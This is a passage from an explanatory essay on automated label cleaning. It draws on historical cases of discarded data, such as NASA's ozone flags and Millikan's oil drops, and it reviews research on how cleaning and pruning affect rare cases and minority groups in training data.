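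So NASA flagged the low values and left them out of its standard results, but did not delete them. Joseph Farman later recalled, in an interview quoted in a reader comment on Gavin's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), that NASA was flagging something like 70% of its October data without anyone looking at it. But he also said that NASA knew about the fall in ozone around January 1985, before his paper came out. The abstract is stronger evidence than either side's memories, and it supports NASA on the main point. Bhartia and McPeters's claim that the team found the problem "within hours" is harder to check, since they made it more than 30 years later.

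Gavin concludes that poor communication slowed the discovery more than too much trust in a program did. That seems right, though the program contributed to the delay. NASA kept the original measurements, so the team could recalculate the values with better profiles. The large number of flags in one region was a clue that individual flags could not give. The independent check should have settled the matter, but it caused further delay because the South Pole readings were wrong.

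### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan himself decided which readings to use in his measurement of the electron's charge, often after seeing the result, whereas a program at NASA applied a fixed limit. Millikan watched tiny oil drops between two metal plates. He timed each drop as it fell under gravity and rose in an electric field, and calculated its charge from the two speeds. He concluded that all the charges were whole multiples of one smallest unit, *e*. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, claimed to have found smaller charges.

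Millikan's 1913 paper reported 58 drops. In one passage he described them as all the drops with a complete series of observations over 60 days. In another he wrote that they were not a selected group but all the drops he had experimented on. This second statement is false, because his *Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks* contain many more drops. *August, 1913*, an account from the American Physical Society, notes that the experiment later led to allegations of misconduct.

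The historian Gerald Holton examined Millikan's notebooks in 1978 and counted about 140 drops. Millikan had written comments such as "Beauty" and "publish" beside some results, and had noted beside others that the value was too low and something must be wrong. Holton argued that Millikan's firm belief in a single unit of charge helped him decide which measurements to trust, while Ehrenhaft accepted readings that Millikan would have blamed on the apparatus. Holton presented this as an example of how scientists use prior beliefs, but later books on scientific fraud used Holton's findings as evidence against Millikan.

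Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, went through the notebooks again in 1981 and counted 175 drops. Millikan had observed 68 of them before mid-February 1912, while he was still getting the apparatus to work properly. He published 58 of the other 107. He excluded many drops for experimental reasons. Some needed an uncertain correction to the formula for air resistance, and others had too few reliable timings. But Franklin found at least one drop that Millikan seems to have excluded mainly because its charge was anomalous, and found that Millikan had used only some of the timings for certain drops.

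Franklin then recalculated *e* from Millikan's original data. According to the encyclopedia article *Robert A. Millikan*, Franklin found that the exclusions did not affect the final value but made its statistical error look smaller. That is still a fault, because readers use the stated error to judge how far to trust a result. The SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* accepts that Millikan misrepresented how much data he had, but argues that his notebooks also show scientific reasons for his choices. Goodstein's *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* calls the accusations against him unreasonably harsh.

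The difficulty of the experiment partly excuses the exclusions, but not the false statement. Niaz reports in *The Oil Drop Experiment* that choosing suitable drops is hard even today. Keeping every drop would have meant including readings from faulty runs. But if an experimenter looks for faults only when the charge comes out wrong, the theory will look better supported than it is.

Millikan's value was also about 0.6% too low, roughly three times his stated uncertainty, because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. The error affected every drop, so no selection of drops could have exposed it.

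### Fixing the rules before seeing the result

The physicist Richard Feynman later claimed that Millikan's figure also misled his successors. Physicists who got a much higher value looked for a mistake, he said, while those who got a value close to Millikan's looked less hard, so the accepted figure rose gradually over several years. Feynman gave no data for this, but physicists take the danger he described seriously.

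Blind analysis is physicists' main defense against bias in choosing which measurements to discard. The analysts hide the final result from themselves, often by having someone add a secret number to it. They then settle the calibration, the corrections and the rules for excluding data. They reveal the result only after agreeing on all of these, and they commit in advance to publishing it whatever it is.

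The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, hid its result from its analysts while they worked. It measured how fast the magnetic axis of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, rotates in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly altered rate and kept the exact figure secret. The analysts could see whether a run was stable and whether a detector had failed, but they couldn't tell whether excluding particular data moved the answer toward the theoretical prediction. They learned the clock's true rate in early 2021, after finishing the analysis.

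Bernoulli wanted observers to have any doubts about a reading before they compared it with the others. Blind analysis is a more reliable form of this advice because it hides the result, so analysts cannot choose which readings to exclude based on the answer that would follow.

Developers who clean labels rarely work this way. Yeh and Li, for example, chose the share of pairs to treat as suspect by seeing which share performed best. That is a normal way to tune a program, but the result will be too favorable if the developer chooses the share using the same test that later measures the program's success. A blind version would set the share on separate data and use the final test only once.

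A rule chosen in advance can still be wrong. NASA set its limit of 180 Dobson units long before anyone knew about the ozone hole, so it could not have chosen the limit to hide the hole, but the limit still flagged the most important readings. Similarly, a developer could fix a limit on neighborhood agreement before seeing any results and still lose every correct warning about pool chemicals.

### Many cases instead of one quantity

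The comparison with labeled data works best when several annotators judge the same text, because their answers resemble repeated readings. A filter that removes annotators for disagreeing can remove honest ones after the careless ones are gone, much as Chauvenet's rule removed Herndon's second reading. Like Chauvenet's rule, Docta's method can also flag suspected errors in data that has none.

But the comparison with astronomy is much weaker for most cleaning programs, because they compare labels on different texts. Herndon's 15 readings all measured the size of one planet. If an astronomer wrongly discards one, the other 14 still measure the same thing, and the variance of the average rises by about 7%. If a program removes the only answer about pool chlorine, thousands of harmless household tips cannot replace it. An unusual label is more like the tall worker in Anscombe's example than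 a measurement error.

A small overall loss can therefore hide a serious one on rare cases. In the earlier invented example, the cleaner raised overall accuracy to 96.9% but wrongly flipped 213 of 9,500 correct labels. That is 2.2%, which sounds like Anscombe's modest premium, but the cleaner flipped 60% of the correct labels on rare cases and only 1% of those on ordinary ones. When repeated readings measure one quantity, the whole loss falls on a single estimate, whereas in a dataset most of it can fall on a few kinds of case. This is one reason to weigh the consequences of each mistake before changing a label.

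Flipping a label has no close equivalent in these disputes, because the flipped label enters training as if an annotator had supplied it. Peirce and Chauvenet wanted to leave suspect readings out. When Anscombe filled in a value for a rejected reading, he did so to simplify the calculation and did not count it as a new measurement.

The satellite's readings were more like labeled data than Herndon's were, because each one measured ozone at a different place and time. Ozone could be normal over most of the world but very low over Antarctica. The software checked the Antarctic readings against profiles from other conditions, much as a model trained on ordinary household tips evaluates the warning about pool chlorine against those tips.

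Labels are easier to recheck than old measurements because the text is still there. Nobody can repeat Herndon's observations of Venus in 1846, but a chemist can read the pool chlorine answer today and decide whether the warning is right. Rechecking works for label errors and for many rare and hard cases, provided the reviewer is reliable, which the South Pole station was not in 1983.

Contested cases are different because they have no single true value for a better instrument to measure. Asking another thousand people about the lynching conversation would show the division among raters more precisely, but it would not turn the smaller group's answers into errors.

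## What happened to rare cases and minority groups after cleaning

Most tests of cleaning programs give one average score for a whole dataset, and that score can rise while accuracy on rare cases falls, as in the invented example of 10,000 labels. Researchers can catch this by measuring tail performance, which means scoring rare, hard or minority-group cases separately. Few have done so, and those who have mostly used photographs or records about people.

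The results depend on what the researchers did to the examples. Flipping suspect labels narrowed some gaps between demographic groups and widened others. Deleting unusual training images badly hurt accuracy on similar images. Pruning, which deletes examples to reduce the computation needed for training, sometimes hurt the weakest classes most. But deleting examples helped the weakest groups when researchers chose which ones to delete with that goal. A result for one of these methods is only indirect evidence about the others.

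### The missing test on safety data

No published experiment appears to have cleaned preference pairs or safety labels and reported separate results for rare types of harm, dialects, languages or harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. PrefCleanBench gives scores only for whole datasets. Docta's gains on "threat" and "severe toxicity" come closest, but each score covers every comment with that label.

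One likely reason is that the test would have to be large. Suppose cleaning lowers a classifier's accuracy on one kind of rare case from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 290 test examples of that kind for each classifier. If the kind occurs once in 500 examples, each classifier's random test set would need about 145,000 examples to include that many. Testing both classifiers on the same examples would usually reduce the number, but the developer would still have to collect rare cases on purpose.

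### Flipping labels in records about people

The most extensive study of automated cleaning and group outcomes is *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (2024). Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues used five datasets of census, credit and health records, ranging in size from 1,000 to 378,817 records. Each task was to predict a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used cleanlab to find suspect labels and flipped all of them, then trained three kinds of classifier on the original and the repaired data. They trained 100 models for each combination of dataset, classifier and repair.

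They never flipped the test labels, so a classifier could not score higher just by repeating cleanlab's mistakes, as it could in one of Docta's tests. But any errors in the original test labels remained.

For each dataset, Guha and colleagues compared a privileged group with a disadvantaged one, defined by sex, race or age. Two of their measures are easiest to explain with loans. Recall is the share of people who would repay a loan that the classifier approves. Precision is the share of approved people who would repay. The gaps are

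Recall gap = TP / (TP + FN) for the privileged group − the same figure for the disadvantaged group,

Precision gap = TP / (TP + FP) for the privileged group − the same figure for the disadvantaged group,

where TP counts correct approvals, FN counts wrong refusals and FP counts wrong approvals. The table shows how often each repair made a gap clearly worse or better. Each result is for one combination of dataset, group, classifier and repair method.

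| Repair | Gap | Results | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping suspect labels | Recall | 21 | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| Flipping suspect labels | Precision | 21 | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| Filling in missing values | Recall | 108 | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Filling in missing values | Precision | 108 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Replacing outlying numbers | Recall | 189 | 49% | 48% | 4% |
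| Replacing outlying numbers | Precision | 189 | 24% | 61% | 15% |

Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. For these two measures, that conclusion rests almost entirely on the results for missing values and outliers, where 201 were worse and 84 were better. For flipped labels, 11 were worse and 24 were better. The flipped-label results are the relevant ones here, because conversations with a chat model have no missing income figures to fill in, but there are far fewer of them.

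Flipping labels had mixed results. It improved overall accuracy in 13 of the 21 comparisons and lowered it in five. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by two traits, such as Black women and white men, the recall gap improved in all 12 comparisons, but the precision gap worsened in eight. The gap in how often the classifier gives each group the favorable prediction also worsened more than three-quarters of the time. This gap is harder to interpret, because two groups may really differ in how often the favorable outcome occurs.

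A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the disadvantaged group gained. If recall falls from 80% to 65% for the privileged group and stays at 60% for the other, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but neither group is better off. Guha and colleagues gave different accounts of the precision result in two versions of their article. In the accepted manuscript, they say the classifiers gave fewer favorable predictions to disadvantaged groups. In the published article, they say the classifiers were more likely to give undeserved favorable predictions to the privileged group. Comparing each group's scores before and after cleaning would be a better way to tell whether the disadvantaged group gained than counting wider and narrower gaps.

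The figures also differ from those in a 2023 conference paper, in which Guha and colleagues reported that flipping labels improved accuracy in 38 of 42 comparisons and never lowered it, while fairness worsened in 14 and improved in 10. The later study added comparisons by age and sex for some datasets. Guha and colleagues also report fixing a bug in the testing software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method, but they do not say whether it explains the difference. The later figures deserve more weight because the researchers ran the whole study twice and got the same results.

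This is a useful test of cleanlab, which developers also use on text, but the data differ greatly from safety labels. Each record has only a few fields, and the label usually states a fact about a person instead of a judgment about a text. The disadvantaged groups are also often large. Women are not rare in a census, so a result for women as a whole is weak evidence about a kind of example that occurs a few times in 10,000.

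### Whether minority groups attract more flags

In the conference paper by Guha and colleagues, cleanlab flagged label errors in clearly different shares of the two groups in six comparisons, and in four of them it flagged more of the privileged group. If cleaning programs mistake unusual labels for errors, they might be expected to flag more labels in minority groups instead. Missing values followed group membership more closely and were more common among disadvantaged groups in four of six comparisons.

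This is evidence against the simple claim that cleanlab singles out minorities. But Guha and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong. Errors may be spread evenly across groups, or they may be more common in disadvantaged groups and harder for cleanlab to find there.

The second possibility is plausible because of how confident learning works. In the earlier example, cleanlab flags an "unsafe" label only if the model gives "safe" a probability of at least 92%. Suppose the model was trained on few comments in a certain dialect and never gives either label a probability above 80% for them. Cleanlab will then flag none of the "unsafe" labels on those comments, even the wrong ones. A low number of flags can therefore mean that the labels are good or that the model's predictions for the group are too uncertain to trigger flags.

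Cleaning can affect groups differently even when it flags their labels at equal rates, because the labels may be changed in different directions. In the heart disease data, 57.7% of the suspect labels in the privileged group were apparent false positives, compared with 52.2% in the disadvantaged group. If a program flagged 5% of the comments in each of two dialects, but mostly changed "safe" to "unsafe" in the first and "unsafe" to "safe" in the second, a classifier trained on those labels would learn to be stricter with the first dialect. A developer should therefore count label changes by direction as well as by group.

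### The cost of leaving errors in place

Wrong labels can also do more damage to smaller groups, which is a reason to clean them. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* by adding label errors at random. One of their five datasets was Civil Comments, with 1.82 million comments grouped by sex, and the others contained census and credit records.

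Adebayo and colleagues looked mainly at calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 comments a 70% probability of being toxic, about 70 of them should be toxic. Calibration error measures how far the probabilities are from this ideal. They flipped up to 30% of the test labels while keeping the model fixed, and separately flipped training labels and trained new models.

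In both tests, the calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. According to the abstract of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, the average change for the minority group was 1.5 times the change for the majority. If wrong labels raised the majority's calibration error by 20%, they would typically raise the minority's by about 30%. Even if only 5% of training labels were wrong, the results for minority groups could change noticeably.

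Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble learning a pattern from a small group once some of the training labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a group of 1,000 still has 900 correct examples, but a group of 20 has only 18. Wrong test labels make an audit of the model less reliable, and they most easily distort the results for the smaller group.

This result supports cleaning only if the program removes more label errors from the smaller group than it adds. A label the program flips by mistake is also an error, so a small group is likely to be sensitive to those mistakes too. They may do more harm than the random errors in this study if they all push the model in the same direction on one kind of case.

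Adebayo and colleagues also tested training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. One, DivideMix, treats suspect labels as missing and replaces them with pseudo-labels, which is close to automatic relabeling. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which images with inverted colors or brightness were a 30% minority. With these methods, the majority group's calibration stayed fairly stable while fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but the minority group's suffered even at low error rates. The methods therefore mainly benefited the larger group, although the minority was artificial, which limits how far this result applies to people or dialects.

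A more targeted form of relabeling had the opposite effect. Adebayo and colleagues estimated how much changing each training label would alter a group's calibration error on a test set, by calculating how the change would shift the model's parameters and how that shift would affect the error. They deliberately flipped 20% of the labels, then relabeled the 20% of training examples with the highest estimated effect and trained a simple model for one more pass. Calibration improved for every group, and improved most for the smallest.

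The conditions were favorable because the errors were random and the researchers changed as many labels as they had added errors. The method also needed a test set with known groups and labels that could be treated as correct. But the result is good evidence that relabeling need not favor the majority. The choice of labels to change matters, and this method chose them by their effect on groups instead of by their agreement with similar examples.

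### Removing the most unusual training images

The strongest evidence that deletion can harm rare cases comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They studied images that a network classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. Their measure of memorization for a training example *i* is

mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*).

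If networks label a photograph of a bee correctly 98% of the time when it is in their training data and 10% of the time when it isn't, the photograph's memorization score is the difference, 0.88. Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing those trained with a given image to those trained without it.

These memorization scores are closely related to the held-out predictions in confident learning. Networks usually fit nearly all their training images, so the first term is close to 1 and the score is roughly 1 minus the held-out accuracy. Confident learning would therefore tend to flag the labels of images with high memorization scores. Feldman and Zhang found that these images were a mixture of unusual examples, ambiguous ones and plain errors.

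On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. These images, whose labels were hard to predict, helped the network's accuracy more than typical images did, even though there were errors among them.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of images in which a memorized training image strongly affected the network's accuracy on a test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Of the 888 affected test images, 774 depended strongly on only one training image. Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

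| Test images | Number | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| Strongly affected by a removed image | 888 | 72.1% | 45.4% |
| The rest | 9,112 | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Accuracy fell by 2.5 points overall, which would look modest in a report on a cleaning program, but it fell by 27 points on the 888 affected images, which accounted for almost all of the loss. The removed images were also unusually important for accuracy. Training on a random 70% of the data, which leaves out 15,000 images, lowered accuracy to 72.3%, only slightly below the accuracy after removing about a thousand chosen images.

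The 27-point fall overstates the effect of a typical cleaner. Feldman and Zhang chose test images that depended on the training images being removed, so a large fall was likely. Some of the pairs with the strongest effects were near duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, which are common in CIFAR-100. These pairs inflate the result, although more than 80% of the effects were below the level where such pairs were usual.

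An ordinary cleaner would also remove fewer of the memorized images. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images, or 36%, had a memorization score above 0.25, while confident learning flagged 4.6% of the original labels in the test by Li and colleagues. Some of the valuable images would therefore be kept, but those with the highest scores would be most at risk of removal. Neither study reports how many of the flagged images were also valuable.

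The effect depends on how varied the data are. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it has thousands of examples of each digit and most of them look much alike. Safety data are more like CIFAR-100, because one label can cover threats, drug advice, slurs and chemical hazards. If a dataset has only one answer about pool chlorine, that answer could affect how a model handles a later question about pool chemicals, much as one photograph can affect how a model classifies another.

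Losing an example does less harm if the model has already learned what the example would teach. Language models have an advantage over these networks because they have read a great deal of text before they see any safety labels. A language model may already know that pool chemicals can react, and so need few examples to classify the warning correctly. Another of Feldman and Zhang's tests gives some support for this. They took features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random 70% samples. Accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as with all the data. When they retrained the whole network on such samples, accuracy was 72.3%.

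But those features came from a network that had been trained on the missing images and their labels. A language model's pretraining data contains facts about chemicals, but not necessarily the developer's rule for labeling advice about them. Deleting a rare safety example could therefore do little harm when general knowledge is enough to label it correctly, but a lot when the label depends on a policy or on how a community uses a word.

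### Pruning and the weakest classes

Pruning methods select a smaller training set that should give nearly the same accuracy with less compute. The examples they delete need not be mislabeled. Their results still matter for cleaning by removal, because cleaning can also delete correctly labeled examples by mistake.

The damage can fall mainly on classes that a model already classifies poorly. *DRoP* (2024) examined several pruning methods on two image collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the Dynamic Uncertainty method removed more images from classes where a model trained on the full data had low accuracy. This greatly widened the differences in accuracy between classes, while average accuracy remained what the paper calls "deceptively strong".

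*RCAP* (2026) makes the same criticism of newer methods that change the chosen subset during training. It argues that they overlook accuracy on the worst-performing group, even when every class has the same number of examples. In CIFAR-10, for instance, images of cats and dogs have a higher loss than images of other classes. A label-cleaning program that deletes high-loss examples from the whole dataset would therefore delete a larger share of correctly labeled cats and dogs than of other classes, unless it set a separate threshold for each class, as confident learning does.

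There is also good evidence that pruning can do little harm to the hardest classes. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with networks trained on a pruned 80% of it. Accuracy stayed similar across the 1,000 classes in all three comparisons. The classes with the lowest accuracy lost slightly more than the easier ones, but the paper describes the effect as small.

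These findings are compatible. Removing a fifth of ImageNet leaves about a thousand images in a typical class, enough for the network to learn what the class looks like. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a method that concentrates its removals on a few difficult classes can leave those classes with very few images. Most label cleaners remove a smaller share than either kind of pruning, and some of the examples they remove are mislabeled. *Beyond neural scaling laws* therefore gives reason to doubt that light cleaning will ruin performance on a whole class of ordinary size.

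The ImageNet study is weaker evidence about rare cases inside a class. Suppose 1% of the test images labeled "airplane" show an unusual view, such as the runway from the pilot's seat. If pruning lowers accuracy on these from 70% to zero, accuracy for the class falls by only 0.7 points. The small loss in the study could easily include a failure like this. "Unsafe" is a much broader class than "airplane", so a score for all unsafe texts could hide the loss of many different kinds.

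### Removing examples to help the weakest group

Deletion can also improve tail performance considerably. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) removed the training examples that most harmed a model's performance on its weakest groups. They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

In one task, a model classifies faces as old or young. If the training photographs show mostly old men and young women, the model may use gender as a shortcut and do badly on old women and young men. A correctly labeled photograph of a young woman can strengthen this shortcut. Agreement-based cleaning would have no grounds to remove it, since its label matches those of many similar photographs.

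D3M first estimates how much each training example *i* raises or lowers the model's log-odds of the right answer on a set of validation examples. It averages these effects within each group *g* to get τ(*g*, *i*). It then combines the groups into one score:

A(*i*) = Σ *w*(*g*) τ(*g*, *i*), where *w*(*g*) = exp(ℓ(*g*)) / Σ exp(ℓ(*g*′)).

Here ℓ(*g*) is the model's average loss on group *g*, so groups with higher loss count for more. D3M removes every example with a negative score. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.2 and another 1.2, which gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A training example that raises the first group's log-odds by 0.02 and lowers the second's by 0.01 has a score of about −0.002, so D3M removes it. With equal weights, its score would be positive and D3M would keep it.

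Jain and colleagues tested this on three image tasks and one text task, in which a model judges how two sentences relate. The table compares worst-group accuracy for D3M, standard training, *Just Train Twice* (which repeats misclassified examples), and a method that removes examples until the groups are equal in size.

| Method | Age of a face | Blond hair | Type of bird | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
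| Standard training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Removal to equalize groups | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

D3M beat standard training by 9 to 44 points and had the best result of these four methods on every task. Its gain was smallest on sentence pairs, the task closest to safety data. Equalizing the groups barely helped there, although it requires a group label for every training example. On the face data, the balancing method that Jain and colleagues compared with D3M removed 2.4 times as many examples as D3M did.

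*Just Train Twice* also beat standard training on all four tasks. These datasets contain groups that models get wrong because they rely on a shortcut. Many of the misclassified examples are therefore useful, and a program that deleted high-loss examples would probably remove them.

D3M deletes examples without checking whether their labels are wrong, so its success does not show that label-cleaning tools such as Docta or cleanlab would help minority groups. It does show that the number of deleted examples is a poor predictor of harm. Feldman and Zhang caused a large loss on certain images by deleting at most 2% of a dataset, while Jain and colleagues helped weak groups by deleting other examples.

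D3M needs a validation set with a group label on each example. A developer could label comments by dialect or type of harm, and D3M would then favor training examples that help the model on the groups where it performs worst. If the developer didn't think to include household chemicals as a group, the method would not directly protect the warning about pool chlorine. It also takes a lot of computing, since Jain and colleagues normally estimate the effects of training examples with 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

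AUTO-D3M, another version of the method, finds the groups itself. It looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest. In the tests, the weaker group was set to contain 35% of the validation examples in each class. That setting suits a large group that suffers from a shared shortcut, but a kind of case that occurs once in 500 examples would make up only a tiny part of such a group.

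Jain and colleagues point out that no method can solve the general problem without some information about the groups. If each example could count as its own group, any model that made a single mistake would have a worst-group accuracy of zero. Methods like theirs work because the groups people care about usually have many members with something in common. An isolated warning may have no similar examples in the validation set, so a developer would need other evidence that its label is right.

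## Telling a rare correct label from a wrong one

Wrong labels and correct labels on exceptions can get the same agreement score, so a developer needs other information to tell them apart. A developer can start by estimating how common each is in the dataset.

### The odds and the costs

Suppose 5% of a dataset's labels are errors and 1% are correct labels on exceptions. By Bayes' rule,

flagged errors / flagged exceptions = (5% / 1%) × (chance of flagging an error / chance of flagging an exception).

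If the program flags rare correct labels and wrong labels at the same rate, it will flag five wrong labels for every rare correct one, so one in six flagged labels will be correct. That share will be higher if the program also flags some ordinary correct labels.

Flipping six of these labels corrects five and corrupts one. Whether this is a good trade depends on the costs. Let *w* be the probability that a flagged label is wrong, *E* the cost of keeping an error and *X* the cost of losing an exception. Flipping helps only if

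*w* × *E* > (1 − *w*) × *X*.

If a label has a five-sixths chance of being wrong (*w* = 5/6), flipping it does net harm when losing an exception is more than five times as bad as keeping an error. If losing an exception is 20 times as bad, the developer should flip a label only when it is more than 95% likely to be wrong. The same rule works for removal, but *X*, the ratio of the two harms, is usually smaller because the model loses an example without learning a false label.

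A few scattered errors may do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's score on safety questions stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 at every level of label noise short of completely random labels, although its scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. The reward model in *PaTaRM* (2025) reached a higher peak score with 10% to 20% of its labels flipped than with none. Errors concentrated in one subject are more dangerous, as the reversed medical and financial labels showed, so *E* is not always small.

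The odds that a surprising label is correct also vary within a dataset. In the earlier example of 1,000 household tips, 30 of the 40 "unsafe" labels were correct, so the odds there are 3 to 1 in favor, even if they are 5 to 1 against in the dataset as a whole. A developer who applied the overall odds would flip all 40 labels, including the 30 correct ones.

More evidence helps if it differs between errors and exceptions. A program that flags 80% of errors but 20% of exceptions raises the ratio of errors to exceptions from 5:1 to 20:1 among the labels it flags, so one flagged label in 21 is correct. A program that flags 99% of both finds more errors but leaves the ratio at 5:1.

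### What a model's training history adds

Confident learning uses a model's predictions at the end of training. Other methods track predictions throughout training, in case those for mislabeled examples change differently from those for rare but correctly labeled ones. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a language model gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They called the average of these probabilities the example's confidence and the standard deviation its variability. When both were low, the model had kept getting the example wrong, and they suspected that many such examples were mislabeled.

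"Dataset Cartography" tested whether a model's confidence in a label can reveal labeling errors. The researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, and confidence alone separated the flipped labels from the others perfectly. They then applied the same method to the original labels in WinoGrande and in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and reviewed a sample of the flagged examples without seeing the labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of these examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, as were 76% in SNLI. The rest were clear and correctly labeled. The artificial test was easier because the researchers had flipped labels only on examples that the model found easy, where errors stand out most.

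Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained models on a third of the data, chosen in different ways. The table shows accuracy on tests made separately from the training data.

| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 86.0% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| A random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| The third with the lowest confidence | 87.2% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
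| The third with the highest variability | 87.6% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 83.9% |

Models trained on the low-confidence third did slightly better on unfamiliar tests than models trained on the full dataset, even though that third probably contained most of the label errors. This is a good reason not to delete low-confidence examples in bulk. But the method flagged only about 3% of SNLI as mislabeled, so the result doesn't show that the examples with the very lowest confidence are useful.

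Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, measured how far a model favors the given label over its strongest rival:

AUM = the average, over all training passes, of (score of the given label − highest score of any other label).

"Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking" sets its cutoff for the area under the margin (AUM) by planting errors. In a dataset with ten classes, it moves one example in 11 to an invented eleventh class, so all of these labels are wrong. It then treats an original label as suspect if its AUM is below the 99th percentile for the planted errors. A second run plants errors in different examples so that the ones used in the first run can be checked too.

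Removing the suspect images, 13% of CIFAR-100, lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On CIFAR-10, the method removed 3.0% of the images and the error fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. But Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, put the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 below 0.5%. If that is right, more than four-fifths of the removed images had correct labels. Losing them did not hurt average accuracy, but that average is a poor guide to accuracy on the unusual images that the model needed them to classify.

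The method did badly when errors followed a strict pattern. When Pleiss and colleagues relabeled 40% of each CIFAR-10 class as the next class, removing suspect examples lowered the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best rival method reached 16.0%. The model could partly learn the pattern, so the real errors looked less suspect than the planted ones. Safety datasets with two labels have a similar pattern, because an unsafe text can only be mislabeled "safe". The method still worked well with 20% errors of this type, so the weakness matters most in parts of a dataset where annotators often make the same mistake.

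The bigger problem for rare cases is that similar examples with different labels can cause a low AUM. According to Pleiss and colleagues, the margin becomes very negative when such examples push the model away from the given label. Harmless household tips would push it away from the label on the pool chlorine answer. An uncommon breed of dog is at less risk, because other dogs have the same label even if few look quite like it.

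### Which examples a model forgets

Maini and colleagues used forgetting to separate mislabeled examples from rare ones. They trained a network on half of a dataset until its predictions matched every label. They then continued training on the other half and recorded when the prediction for each example from the first half permanently stopped matching its label. Networks tended to forget mislabeled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones hardly at all.

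The idea is that a mislabeled dog conflicts with the correctly labeled dogs in the second half, so further training soon corrects the prediction. A rare example may have nothing similar in the second half, so its prediction may not change.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% random errors, forgetting time had an AUC of 0.938, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong label looked more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one about 94% of the time. The time at which the network first learned an example scored 0.740. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time scored 0.865, below the 0.899 for a count of how often the network was right during training, but combining learning and forgetting times raised the score to 0.926. The ten quickly forgotten film reviews that Maini and colleagues published were all mislabeled, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which was labeled "negative".

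They also tested rare groups by combining CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad ones, each with five subgroups containing 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned the smaller subgroups later, but how quickly it forgot them had almost no relation to their size. Among these methods, this is the best evidence that a cleaner can avoid penalizing examples for being rare. Removing the images that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than removing images at random, while removing the quickly forgotten ones reduced it less.

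However, even the smallest subgroup had 32 images, some of them in the second half. Maini and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that a rare example has almost nothing in common with the rest of the data. The pool chlorine answer has a lot in common with harmless tips, so further training on those tips could make a network forget the answer's label as quickly as a wrong one. Something similar happened when the researchers trained a network to tell horses from airplanes. The first images it forgot included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, which were correctly labeled but had backgrounds resembling those of the other class.

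The result also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network forgets nothing if the rate is too low and can forget almost everything if it is too high. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) makes the broader point that a detector based on training history is only as good as the tuning of the model behind it.

Seedat and colleagues compared 13 detection methods, including AUM, confidence during training and cleanlab, on eight kinds of difficult example. Random label errors were much easier to find than errors that depended on the image, or than correctly labeled images with unusual framing. Methods based on confidence during training were the best general choice. But Seedat and colleagues stress that a high score shows only that an example is difficult, not which kind of difficulty it has. They recommend keeping valid unusual examples in many cases, and perhaps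 collecting more of them.

### When the rare cases form a class

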